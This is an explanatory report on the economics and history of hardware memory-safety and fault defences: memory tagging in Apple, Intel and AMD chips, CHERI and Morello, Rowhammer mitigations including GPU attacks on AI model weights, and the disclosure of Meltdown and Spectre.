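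This is good evidence that MIE would have stopped the spyware of recent years. It is weaker evidence about future attacks, because Apple tested its own product and did not publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work. Apple also acknowledges that some flaws remain, including overflows within a single object, though it calls them extremely rare.

Apple avoided the deadlock between hardware and software because it controls the chip, the operating system and the allocators, as DSIT's study predicted such companies would. The work still took five years. Demand from ordinary buyers probably played little direct part. Privacy Guides' *Memory Integrity Enforcement Changes the Game on iOS* (2025) describes MIE as the most relevant new feature for journalists, lawyers and activists, but says it "wasn't highly advertised at all". However, Apple sells the iPhone partly on its reputation for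 security, and a widely reported spyware case can damage that reputation even if it affects only a few people.

### Intel and AMD agree on a design

Intel and AMD compete for the same customers, but in October 2024 they set up the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group to agree on new features for their shared instruction set. A year later they announced ChkTag (pronounced "check tag"), a common design for memory tagging. In *ChkTag*, an Intel blog post from October 2025, Evangelista gives two reasons for the design: memory errors are a leading source of security flaws, as several governments have pointed out, and software checkers are too slow for finished products.

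The post does not mention competition from Arm or Apple, but the technology news site OSnews thinks it mattered, writing that with tagging becoming normal on Arm, the x86 world "can't sit idly by". Apple's launch cannot have started the project, because leaders of the group mentioned the work on 27 August 2025, 13 days before Apple's announcement. Pressure from Arm is plausible, though, because Pixel phones had offered MTE for almost two years by then.

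A joint design removes one obstacle, since software makers will not have to support two incompatible versions. It only partly solves the dilemma between rival chipmakers that Hastings and Sethumadhavan described. Neither company is bound to build the feature, so either could still leave it out to save chip area or gain speed.

ChkTag lets compilers control which instructions check tags, so developers can protect risky code and skip the checks where speed matters more. The system can often set aside memory for tags only when a program needs it. According to AMD (2025), programs built for ChkTag will also run on processors without it, so a software maker can ship one version to everybody before most customers have the hardware. This helps, but MPX programs could also run on older processors, and developers still abandoned MPX. The slowdown from checking tags will probably matter more, and neither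 Intel's post nor AMD's gives a figure for it.

The group also gives operating-system developers a chance to object early. AMD had learned why this matters with Upper Address Ignore, which would have let programs store tags in the upper bits of pointers. In 2022, the Linux news site LWN reported that kernel developers were resisting the feature because they thought it fitted badly with the rest of the system. They had told AMD about the problems some time before. LWN expected the feature to go mostly unused without kernel support. When Intel and AMD founded the advisory group in 2024, they included Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, along with Google and Microsoft.

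The schedule has slipped. In October 2025, AMD expected the full specification by the end of that year. In July 2026, Mhassni still expected it "later in 2026". By then the feature had been renamed Memory Tagging Technology. In preparation, Intel had posted Linux patches in March to adapt its own pointer-tagging support, but its June 2026 reference manual for future instructions has no chapter on memory tagging.

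AMD's 2025 announcement listed ChkTag alongside ACE, a set of instructions for the matrix multiplication that AI programs rely on. ACE has a detailed public specification, the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group's *AI Compute Extensions (ACE) Specification* (2026), dated 22 October 2026. The difference between the two may reflect stronger demand for AI performance, or tagging may be harder to design because it affects applications, operating systems and firmware.

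None of the announcements gives a date for a processor with tagging, and the group's approval does not determine one. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Intel celebrate first anniversary of x86 alliance* discussed other approved features, some of them already in Intel chips, but could only speculate about whether AMD would add them in its next processor generation or the one after. Past cases suggest a long wait. Intel took four years to get from the specification of its shadow stacks to a product, and Apple shipped Enhanced MTE three years after Arm specified it. At that pace, a specification published at the end of 2026 would lead to chips in 2029 or 2030, although Intel and AMD may already have started designing the circuits.

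### AI as a reason for tagging, and as a threat to it

Mhassni argues that AI has made such features more urgent. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which Intel is a partner, and reported that its Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. Most were memory-safety errors. Such errors were also the majority in earlier counts by people. Microsoft attributes about 70% of its catalogued vulnerabilities to memory safety, Google's Chromium project gives a similar share for its serious security bugs, and at Mozilla the figure was 32 of 34 critical and high-severity bugs. On this view, AI finds the same kinds of bugs that people do, but much faster.

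If attackers can find flaws quickly and cheaply, developers may not be able to fix them all in time, and owners may not install the fixes. Unlike a patch for a single bug, tagging can stop attacks that use bugs nobody has found yet. Mhassni adds that much critical infrastructure will keep running memory-unsafe code because nobody can rewrite it quickly.

More frequent attacks should also make buyers willing to pay more for protection. In the earlier example of a chipmaker and a software maker, that could raise each company's gain from 1 to 3, which is more than its cost of 2. Government guidance could have the same effect. Mhassni quotes advice in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, treats hardware protection as an acceptable alternative to memory-safe languages.

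Intel sells the processors, so it has a commercial interest in promoting tagging. Its tagging feature cannot help with bugs that AI finds before the chips exist. Developers can also use the same AI models to find and fix flaws before release, which would reduce the need for tagging in new programs. The case for tagging is strongest for old, poorly maintained software, though its owners may also be slow to buy new computers.

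AI can help attackers get around tagging, too. In May 2026, the security firm Calif reported what it believed to be the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on hardware protected by MIE. The attack gave an ordinary user of an M5 Mac full control of the machine. It combined two bugs and changed only data, without redirecting the program's instructions. One of Calif's researchers found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit, but Calif says getting past MIE still took human expertise.

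The result is consistent with Apple's tests, because Apple's researchers had mostly tried to rebuild spyware attacks on iPhones, whereas Calif attacked a Mac from an account already on the machine. An attacker on the internet would first need another way to gain access to the Mac. Calif gave Apple its report before publishing the technical details, and according to Private DevOps, a technical blog, Apple credited the firm with a fix in macOS 26.5.

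Apple had already conceded in its post that "there's no such thing as perfect security" and described its aim as making spyware far more expensive to develop and maintain. Calif largely agrees, writing that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof". But if cost is the measure, a week's work by a small team with an AI model is worrying. Apple designed MIE before such models existed, and its estimate of the cost of an attack may already be too high.

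## CHERI: a university design on its way to commercial chips

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) does not depend on a secret, unlike memory tagging, which uses short labels that an attacker may guess or steal. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, began the project in 2010. Since then, they and their partners have tried to get CHERI adopted through research papers, prototypes, a full-scale test chip, start-up companies and standards. In 2026 a start-up received its first small CHERI chips from the factory, but no mainstream phone, PC or server processor has the feature.

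### How a capability works

An ordinary pointer is a number, and an attacker who can change it can make the program read or write somewhere else. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which are pointers with limits that the processor enforces. On a 64-bit processor, a capability is 128 bits long. Half of those bits hold the address, and the other half hold permissions, such as reading, writing or running code, and the compressed bounds of the memory the capability may reach. One extra bit, which software cannot switch on directly, marks the capability as valid.

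If the array of ten 8-byte items from the MPX example starts at address 4,000, the program receives a capability with a lower bound of 4,000 and an upper bound of 4,080, the first address past the end. The program can read the tenth item, which occupies bytes 4,072 to 4,079. An eleventh item would start at 4,080, so the processor raises an error instead of reading it. The draft CHERI standard from RISC-V International (2024), the body that maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, requires this check for every byte. An 8-byte read starting at 4,076 therefore also fails, although half of it lies inside the array.

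If an attacker tries to replace a capability in memory with one that has wider bounds, any ordinary write to that location clears the validity bit, and the processor will not use the contents as a pointer. Programs can make new capabilities only from valid ones, and they can narrow the bounds and permissions but never widen them. The processor starts with one or more capabilities, typically covering all of memory, and every other capability is derived from these.

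This design avoids MPX's slow table lookups and its errors in multithreaded programs, because a capability and its bounds move through the processor as a single unit. But every pointer takes up twice as much memory. Compressing the bounds also makes them less precise for large objects, so the software that allocates memory sometimes has to add padding.

Bounds do not stop a program from using memory after releasing it, because the old capability is still valid. CHERI systems can deal with this by quarantining released memory, so that no other part of the program can reuse it until software has found and cancelled the capabilities that point into it. This search takes time, but the validity bit makes it reliable by distinguishing real pointers from numbers that happen to look like addresses.

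Microsoft's security researchers studied the company's critical memory-safety flaws from 2019 to see how many CHERI would have stopped. They counted a flaw as stopped if it would no longer have needed a security update, according to a presentation by Arm's chief architect, Grisenthwaite (2022). *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform* (Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) reports that CHERI would have stopped at least two-thirds of the flaws. That figure assumes that the system also cancels old capabilities and clears memory before handing it out. Part of the analysis was abstract, so the figure is an estimate, not a count of blocked attacks.

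### Dividing a program into compartments

Capabilities can also limit the damage from flaws that CHERI does not prevent. Suppose a messaging app uses a library to decode pictures. On an ordinary processor, an attacker who takes over the library with a malicious picture can read everything the app can, including private messages. With CHERI, the app can give the library one capability for reading the picture and another for writing the result. The library then has no valid pointer to the messages and cannot make one.

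Browsers already do something similar by running parts of themselves as separate processes, but switching between processes is slow. Grisenthwaite and colleagues cite prototypes in which CHERI cut the time spent switching by orders of magnitude. That could appeal to chipmakers more than memory safety does, because buyers can measure speed. However, developers have to decide where to divide each program, which takes more work than recompiling it. Grisenthwaite and colleagues considered it an open question whether the benefits seen in small studies would carry over to commercial software.

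### Public money and a full-scale test chip

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the early work, at first through CRASH, a programme for redesigning computers to resist attack. The researchers tested their designs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. By 2013 they had an experimental tablet running a CHERI operating system and applications, according to the University of Cambridge (2022). They extended the older MIPS instruction set first and RISC-V later. Arm began working with them in 2014.

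FPGA prototypes ran at about 100 MHz, too slow for large-scale trials of desktop or server software. They also could not show whether the extra checks would slow down a fast modern processor. Testing that required a manufactured chip, but no company had a commercial reason to pay for one.

The UK government announced the Digital Security by Design programme in January 2019. The government committed £70 million, and industry was to contribute £117 million. *Designing Through The Stack* (Slesinger, Coles-Kemp and colleagues, 2022) explains that the programme's founders regarded the deadlock between hardware and software as a market failure. DSIT reported that by 2024 private investment was ahead of the programme's 2023 target of £50 million and included contributions from Google and Microsoft.

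With this support, Arm built a prototype processor called Morello. The schedule allowed only 12 months for the design, so Arm's engineers added capabilities to an existing server core, the Neoverse N1, instead of designing a new one. The chip had four cores running at 2.5 GHz. According to Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), the first boards went to industry partners in January 2022. By 2023, about 50 institutions had received some 450 boards, which cost around $10,000 each.

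While Arm was still working on the design, researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh set out to prove mathematically that no sequence of instructions could give a program more access than it started with, except through the defined ways of passing control to another part of the system. Arm's description of the instruction set ran to 62,000 lines. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers. The researchers found three errors that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm fixed them before tape-out. The proof covers the instruction set but not the circuits that implement it, and it does not rule out attacks that measure timing.

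The academics' help was unusually useful to a chipmaker because they worked to Arm's schedule, checked weekly versions of the design, and caught mistakes that would have been very hard to fix in finished chips.

### How much Morello slowed programs down

The new circuits added less than 6% to the area of the processor cores and their caches, and Morello reached its target speed. The circuits had a larger effect on running programs. In *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (2023), Watson, Clarke and colleagues ran seven programs from a standard benchmark collection, covering tasks such as data compression, video compression and path-finding. They used FPGA copies of Morello, which let them change the design after the real chip was finished. The copies ran at roughly 10 MHz, so the benchmarks took about a week.

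| Version tested | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built, with full protection | 30.5% |
| Morello as built, with software that avoids slow jumps | 15.2% |
| The same software, with a faster check when storing capabilities | 7.7% |
| The same, with a longer queue for writes | 6.3% |
| Estimate for an optimised design | 2.2–3.2% |

Half of the initial slowdown came from jumps between parts of a program. Each jump could change the bounds on the code the program was allowed to run. Morello could not predict the new bounds, so it sometimes had to wait for them. The researchers avoided the delay by compiling the programs so that these bounds stayed the same, which weakens the protection. They expected a commercial design to predict the bounds and keep full protection.

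For the lowest estimate, the researchers made pointers 128 bits long in ordinary programs that didn't use capabilities. This measures the slowdown from larger pointers, which they consider the main slowdown that no redesign can remove. The estimate is plausible, but it assumes that Arm's engineers could eliminate nearly all the other delays. The researchers also helped create CHERI, and they ran every test with use-after-free protection for applications turned off.

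Programs that use many pointers can slow down more. In tests of a Python interpreter on Morello, *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) found that programs still took 1.4 to 2 times as long after the researchers had fixed several problems. Much of the delay seemed to come from an immature compiler. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) reports that the processor's cache holds only half as many capabilities as ordinary pointers. Copying data was not notably slower, so how much a database slows down depends heavily on what it is doing.

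Adapting software to CHERI required few code changes. One engineer moved a desktop environment of 6 million lines to CHERI in three months and changed less than 0.03% of it. Watson and colleagues estimate that by late 2023, more than 70 organisations had adapted over 100 million lines of open-source software.

The work is sometimes harder than it looks from those totals. Old versions of the Perl language and the GCC compiler would not run in the Morello benchmarks without further changes, and work on Google's JavaScript engine was still in progress. The Python study found that a program can work correctly on CHERI but run far too slowly because its developers tuned it for smaller pointers.

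### Arm's decision and the market for phones

In 2023, Grisenthwaite and Barnes of Arm and four co-authors from Cambridge wrote that Arm expected to offer a form of CHERI in future products if the trials produced compelling arguments for it. Arm has since helped measure improved versions of Morello and worked on porting Linux and GCC to Morello, but it has not announced a commercial processor with CHERI.

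The technical results were good enough to justify more work, so the main obstacle was probably demand. DSIT's 2024 study found that no customer was willing to order a commercial successor to Morello. Phones were the obvious market because they sell in large numbers and their sales fund much of Arm's most advanced design work. Only a few companies control the main operating systems, and DSIT estimated that winning over any two of them would open up about 60% of the market. But an operating system with CHERI would have to run every existing app in its app store. The people DSIT interviewed agreed that the big software companies were unlikely to ask for CHERI, and that Arm had no economic reason to act alone. They thought new rules or a serious, well-publicised phone breach could change this.

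Arm also had an easier alternative in memory tagging, which gives weaker protection than CHERI but requires fewer changes to software. Both need a similar check when a program writes to memory, and Watson and colleagues note that newer Arm cores already handle such checks much better than the Neoverse N1. Arm's investment in tagging may therefore have made CHERI easier to add later.

DSIT thought the most likely first market was small embedded processors, such as those in sensors, industrial controllers and smart meters. They cost less to design, and many run thousands of lines of code, compared with billions for a phone's operating system and apps. A company with a new product can write everything for CHERI from the start. A device that stays in service for many years also gains more from needing fewer security patches.

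Other industries had good reasons to want CHERI but could not easily pay for it or coordinate its adoption. One telecoms interviewee called it a "game changer", but margins in the industry are thin and operators keep equipment for at least five years. Another said that "we cannot provide security in a business that doesn't make money". Carmakers face safety risks, but they buy from many suppliers, all of whom would have to agree on the change. Some small suppliers had won a place for their technology in a new car but gone out of business before the car went on sale.

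Defence buyers need only thousands or tens of thousands of processors, too few to interest a chipmaker at consumer prices, but they can pay more for something they cannot get elsewhere. The UK's defence ministry ran a £1.5 million competition in which 15 teams tried their software on Morello, and funded a £13 million test of it for aircraft electronics. DSIT thought government purchasing rules could turn this interest into orders.

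These findings come mostly from interviews, many of them with people involved in the programme. The survey had only 14 respondents, 11 of whom had heard of CHERI, a far higher share than one would expect in the wider industry. The pessimism about phones is more convincing because it came from a group with good reason to hope for a large market.

DSIT also criticised the programme for choosing projects that showed the technology worked but rarely showed that it would save or earn a company money. The scheme that lent boards to businesses had reached mostly small firms, because its grants were too small to attract large ones. Slesinger and colleagues found in their interviews and fieldwork that hardware engineers, software developers, manufacturers and users worked largely apart. A board can help to connect these groups, but only if potential buyers of the chip are among those testing it.

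### Start-ups and smaller chips

Microsoft led the adaptation of CHERI to small devices. The result, CHERIoT, is an open-source design for RISC-V microcontrollers, the simple processors inside connected devices. Its developers designed the hardware and a small operating system together, so neither was delayed by the lack of the other. CHERIoT also blocks use-after-free errors, a protection that the Morello benchmarks did not include. In November 2025, the CHERIoT project released version 1.0 of its specification, after almost a year without changes to the instruction set.

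SCI Semiconductor, a British company founded in 2022, is turning the design into a product. Its co-founder David Chisnall came from Microsoft Research. In March 2026, the CHERIoT project announced that the company had received its first ICENI chips from the factory. They run at up to 250 MHz, a tenth of Morello's speed, which is enough for many embedded devices. In May 2024, DSIT predicted that CHERI might be adopted in such devices within two to three years. ICENI's timing fits that forecast, provided that customers now put the chips into products.

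SCI Semiconductor raised £5 million in September 2026, about a year after raising £2.5 million, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). The company reported more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts. Its chief executive called demand "overwhelming", but the government contracts are worth nearly four times as much as the orders. The orders are still significant for a chip that had existed for only six months. SCI also expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to bring it business. The act sets security requirements for connected products but does not require CHERI.

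A start-up could not have taken the same route with a phone processor. SCI's two funding rounds total £7.5 million, while DSIT estimated that developing a phone-class processor costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost of SCI's chip was manageable because the design was open-source and the chip was simple.

Codasip, a European company, sells RISC-V processor designs that other companies build into their own chips. It released a commercial CHERI design without funding from the UK programme, and DSIT thought its main motive was to be first in a new market. Design & Reuse's *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI* (2026) lists development platforms among Codasip's products, so that customers can test the design before committing to a chip. Codasip avoids the cost of manufacturing, but it depends on customers who will pay for a chip of their own. UK chip designers such as EnSilica, which DSIT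 names among the country's main design firms, could help to build one.

Dover Microsystems took a different approach to the same problem. Its product, CoreGuard, also came out of DARPA's CRASH programme, a $100 million effort according to Turner's *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (2026). CoreGuard is an extra layer of hardware that checks each instruction and blocks any that break a set of programmable rules, so a customer can change the rules without changing the circuit. The chipmaker NXP began working with Dover in 2018 to bring CoreGuard to embedded processors, but such an agreement does not guarantee that chips reach customers. Turner also mentions 17 patents, and tests in which government teams tried to break the protection.

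Dover's patents give it something to license, but they can also make chipmakers wary of relying on one small supplier. CHERI's creators did not patent its essential technologies, because they thought software makers would support it only if several instruction sets adopted it. This let Microsoft, Codasip and SCI develop their own versions without asking permission. But it also meant that no single company had the rights and profits that would justify paying for the whole effort.

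### Standards and the search for buyers

If every company builds its own version of CHERI, software makers have to support each one separately. RISC-V International is therefore writing a common standard. Two of the outsiders who worked on Morello are directly involved. In February 2026 the organisation's CHERI interest group elected Alexander Richardson of Google as chair and Simon Moore of Cambridge as vice-chair, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*.

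Progress has been slower than planned. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled the text to be frozen in June 2025 and approved by the organisation's technical committee in August 2025. But in October 2025, the organisation's architects were still discussing how to organise and name the parts of the standard. A draft from May 2026 was marked "stable", meaning that only limited changes were expected. Before ratification, it still needed another review by the architects and, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development*, 30 days of public comment.

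The draft is more complete for small devices than for servers. It lists support for hypervisors, which cloud companies use for virtualization, as experimental. SCI did not wait for the final text, and its first chips use CHERIoT's own specification. CHERIoT's developers plan to base version 2.0 on the common standard and let early customers reuse their source code.

A standard for CHERI helps companies that have already decided to build it. To give other companies a reason to build it, Watson and colleagues from universities and industry called for standards on memory safety itself in *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025). They wanted agreed definitions that would cover safe programming languages as well as hardware such as CHERI, so that buyers could ask for a certain level of protection and compare ways of providing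 it. This addresses the "market for lemons", in which good products lose out because buyers cannot recognise them. DSIT had made a similar recommendation in 2024, urging the government to include memory safety in its purchasing requirements and explain which methods qualify.

Supporters of the technology have also set up the CHERI Alliance, an industry-funded non-profit. In a presentation, the CHERI Alliance (2026) describes its work as technical guidance, promotion and support for open-source developers, across all instruction sets. The Alliance's own survey, *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), found that most activity still consisted of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. Software was advancing quickly, but most organisations were still using FPGAs, development boards or early microcontrollers. The barriers included shortages of production chips and skilled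 engineers, incomplete standards and limited commercial demand. The UK was the most active country, which the Alliance attributed partly to sustained government support.

*CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, 2026) draws on news reports, open data and interviews. Its finding of weak demand is credible because an organisation that promotes CHERI has little reason to understate the design's success. The Alliance named Apple, Google, Microsoft and Ericsson among the important contributors, but taking part in research does not commit them to releasing a product.

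AI could change how much CHERI is worth to these companies. At a CHERI conference in April 2026, Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, described two possible futures in *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026). In one, AI progress levels off and nobody can rewrite the world's C and C++ code, so companies need hardware that protects it. In the other, AI translates most of that code into safer languages. CHERI would still be useful for operating systems, firmware, programs that mix languages, and software that generates code as it runs, such as JavaScript engines.

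AI progress has not levelled off since then, which makes the second future more likely and could shrink the market for CHERI on phones and servers. But AI that can translate a program into a new language can probably also adapt it to CHERI, which usually requires far fewer changes. That would reduce one of the main costs DSIT identified for phones. Rebert's other concern applies in both futures. Prototypes that use hardware to prevent use-after-free errors still carry what he called a "heavy tax", and he thought wide use might require breakthroughs in processor design.

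## Rowhammer and Spectre: attacks that made chipmakers respond

CHERI's supporters have spent years looking for buyers. Researchers who publish a working attack can create demand much faster, because chipmakers then have a problem in products they have already sold. Chipmakers have been dealing with Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips that corrupts data, since 2014. Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, let programs read data they are not allowed to see. In each case, companies quickly released some kind of patch, but most hardware changes took far longer, and some have still not arrived.

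### A fault in most memory modules

A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory controller (the circuit that transfers data between processor and memory) has to refresh every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. As manufacturers packed the cells more tightly, the rows began to disturb each other. If a program makes the memory open and close one row often enough between refreshes, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip. The operating system's access rules do not prevent this, because the program never accesses the rows it corrupts.

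Some people in the industry knew about the problem by 2012, but the first thorough public study came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel in June 2014. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the results. Of 129 memory modules tested from three major manufacturers, 110 (85%) had the fault, including every module from 2012 and 2013. In the weakest cells, 139,000 activations of a nearby row were enough to flip a bit, and more than a million activations fit between two refreshes. A short program without special privileges also flipped bits on ordinary Intel and AMD machines.

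The researchers compared seven remedies. Refreshing memory more often uses more power and slows the system. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that can repair small errors, but the researchers found up to four errors in a single small block of data, more than the usual codes can correct. They preferred their own proposal, PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation). Each time a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability, such as 1 in 1,000. A given neighbour then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being refreshed each time. The chance that it is never refreshed during 139,000 activations is 0.9995^139,000, which is less than 1 in 10^30. PARA does not have to count activations, and it slowed 29 benchmark programs by an average of 0.20%.

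As memory becomes more fragile, the controller has to refresh neighbouring rows more often. If 10,000 activations are enough to flip a bit, the same setting fails about once in 150 attempts, and an attacker can make many attempts per second.

In March 2015, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, used Rowhammer to take full control of a computer from an ordinary program. Companies had to protect machines that customers already owned. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) reports that almost all of them raised the refresh rate, the only practical option for existing memory. Apple credited the 2014 study by Kim and colleagues when it raised the rate. PC makers typically doubled the rate, but in that study errors had stopped only at eight times the normal rate. Later attacks succeeded despite the doubling.

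Intel had put a Rowhammer defence into the memory controllers of some server processors by 2014, too early for Google's attack to have prompted it. Mutlu, who led the academic group, had spent part of 2012 at Intel with three of his students, and two of their Intel collaborators co-wrote the study. Direct work with a chipmaker may therefore have achieved more at this stage than publicity did.

### A fix that nobody could check

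The memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), in which the memory chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. They advertised their newer DDR4 memory as free of Rowhammer but did not disclose how TRR worked, so even their largest customers had to trust this claim.

*TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci et al., 2020) tested that claim on 42 recent DDR4 modules from Samsung, Micron and Hynix, three companies that together held about 95% of the market. None of the known attacks worked. The researchers then used a programmable memory controller to work out, from the pattern of flipped bits, what the chips were doing. They found that TRR was a name for several mechanisms, most of which an attacker could evade. An automated search caused bit flips on 13 of the 42 modules and on 5 of 13 phones. The other modules may not be safe, because the search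 covered only a small part of each one.

Some DDR4 chips were more vulnerable than the older memory. With a suitable pattern, 45,000 activations were enough to flip a bit, about a third of the lowest number in the 2014 study.

Frigo and colleagues also found that Intel's defence was mostly inactive on recent systems, presumably because TRR seemed to make it unnecessary. If so, memory makers' claims about TRR, which nobody could check, had weakened a second line of defence.

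According to Mutlu, TRRespass and another 2020 study caused the industry to reorganise the Rowhammer task group at JEDEC, the memory standards body. The group produced two white papers, and in 2023 SK hynix and Samsung finally published papers on their own defences.

### Counting every activation

JEDEC added a more thorough defence, per-row activation counting (PRAC), to the DDR5 standard in April 2024, according to *ARTA* (2026). That was almost ten years after the 2014 study and four years after TRRespass. The memory chip keeps a count for each row and updates it whenever the row closes. When a count gets too high, the chip alerts the memory controller. The controller may continue normal work for 180 nanoseconds, but must then pause so that the chip can refresh the rows at risk.

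*MOAT* (2024) traces PRAC to Panopticon, a 2021 proposal from researchers at Microsoft. PRAC counts how often each row is activated, and Kim and colleagues had designed PARA to avoid the overhead of such counting. Engineers at the memory makers had ideas similar to Panopticon, since the title of SK hynix's 2023 paper already lists "per-row hammer tracking" as a feature of a DDR5 chip.

Academic proposals normally specify a complete defence, but JEDEC made PRAC optional and left important choices to manufacturers, including when a chip must raise the alert. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) notes that both security and speed depend heavily on how the chip tracks the rows waiting for a refresh. Two modules could therefore both support PRAC but protect their owners to different degrees, and buyers would again be unable to tell which was safer.

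Still, outsiders could examine a public standard much sooner than they could TRR. Within about two months, *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) calculated that PRAC can protect memory in which 20 activations would flip a bit. It also found that PRAC slows normal memory operations and that an attacker can trigger its refreshes to slow down everyone else. In 2025, other researchers found that the timing of PRAC's pauses can leak information, and proposed a remedy.

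It is unclear whether any product uses PRAC. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, knew of no commercial system that did. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) refers to differences between manufacturers' versions, but its experiments use a simulator. One reason for slow adoption may be that PRAC needs changes to both the memory and the controller, so neither manufacturer gains by adding it first. Another may be the slowdown, which Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, put at about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking.

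DDR5 modules already in use remain vulnerable. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google demonstrated an attack called Phoenix on 15 SK hynix modules from 2021 to 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that it got past both the built-in Rowhammer protection and ECC. The tests covered one memory maker and one generation of AMD processors. Google, a very large buyer of memory, has paid for some of this research and for test equipment. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls the strength of current defences against sophisticated attackers an open question.

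Antipov reported in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (October 2026) that AMD had since slowed DDR5 memory to guard against Rowhammer. The slowdown affected ordinary users, although there had been no real-world incidents.

Microsoft avoided waiting for new memory by building a defence called Sigries into the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 server processor. DDR5 already lets a controller trigger a refresh of the rows next to a particular row. Sigries keeps a short list of the busiest rows in each part of the memory, which is enough for normal programs. If a program touches too many rows for the list to track, the controller switches to random refreshes, as in PARA. The idea behind PARA, which dates from 2014, thus became part of a commercial system more than a decade later, through a company that buys memory in bulk and can also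 design the processor that controls it.

Taneja and Qureshi describe Sigries as the first production defence against Rowhammer that a research paper has explained in detail. That detail let them find a mistake in the switch from random refreshes back to the list. Microsoft's design also allows each part of the memory to be vulnerable for up to an hour a year. Taneja and Qureshi calculated that an attacker who targets many parts in turn could exploit this allowance to cause a failure in about a second, compared with 13 years for PARA alone. They had to estimate the exact settings, which Microsoft had not published, so the real system may be safer. Even so, Microsoft now has specific weaknesses to check and two alternative designs to consider. Outsiders could not have offered either if the mechanism had been secret.

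### Graphics memory and AI models

In 2025, Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto showed the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They attacked Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They found only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but a single flip was enough to cut accuracy by 56 to 80% in each of five image-recognition models.

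One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the 16-bit format that the researchers attacked, some bits hold a number's digits and others hold its scale. Flipping the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 makes the number 65,536 times as large, so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,550 and can dominate the other values in the calculation.

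The attack worked only if the attacker shared the GPU with the victim, as can happen in the cloud, and ECC was off. The researchers told Nvidia on 15 January 2025 and later informed the large cloud providers. Nvidia confirmed the problem and asked the researchers to withhold their code until 12 August. It mainly advised customers to turn on ECC, which was already available on workstation GPUs but uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs down.

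That advice held for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to cause far more flips on four Nvidia models, between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also showed that an attacker could take over the system despite ECC. They told Nvidia in April 2026, and the company asked them to keep the attack secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

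Kim and colleagues had reported in 2014 that simple ECC could not correct every Rowhammer error, and other researchers had since defeated it on ordinary computer memory. Nvidia's advice was still a reasonable first step, because following it stopped every GPU attack known at the time and required no new hardware. But the protection relied on attackers causing few errors, and nobody had yet tested how many they could cause.

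### Meltdown and Spectre

Processors predict which instructions they will need and run them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. The discarded work still changes what is in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can detect the change by measuring how long later reads take. Meltdown and Spectre use such traces to reveal secret data. Chip designers had assumed that discarded work left nothing useful to an attacker.

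In Meltdown, a program used data from the operating system's memory in instructions that the processor ran early, before enforcing the rule that forbids this. Nearly all Intel processors of the time had the flaw, as did a few Arm designs, but AMD's did not. Spectre instead causes the processor to predict wrongly, so that another program, or the operating system, exposes its own data while running instructions early. It affected Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and related attacks later reached the protected areas that confidential computing relies on.

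Project Zero reported the flaws to the three companies on 1 June 2017, and several academic teams found them independently. The companies agreed to make them public on 9 January 2018, so that patches for the main operating systems and cloud services would be ready. But Linux developers work in the open, and outsiders began to guess why they were rushing such large changes. Press reports followed, and the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January.

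The delay gave large companies time to prepare, but the developers of OpenBSD, a smaller operating system, received no advance notice. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws only when the public did. Secrecy also limited testing. Intel's first firmware update against Spectre made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January the company told customers to stop installing it.

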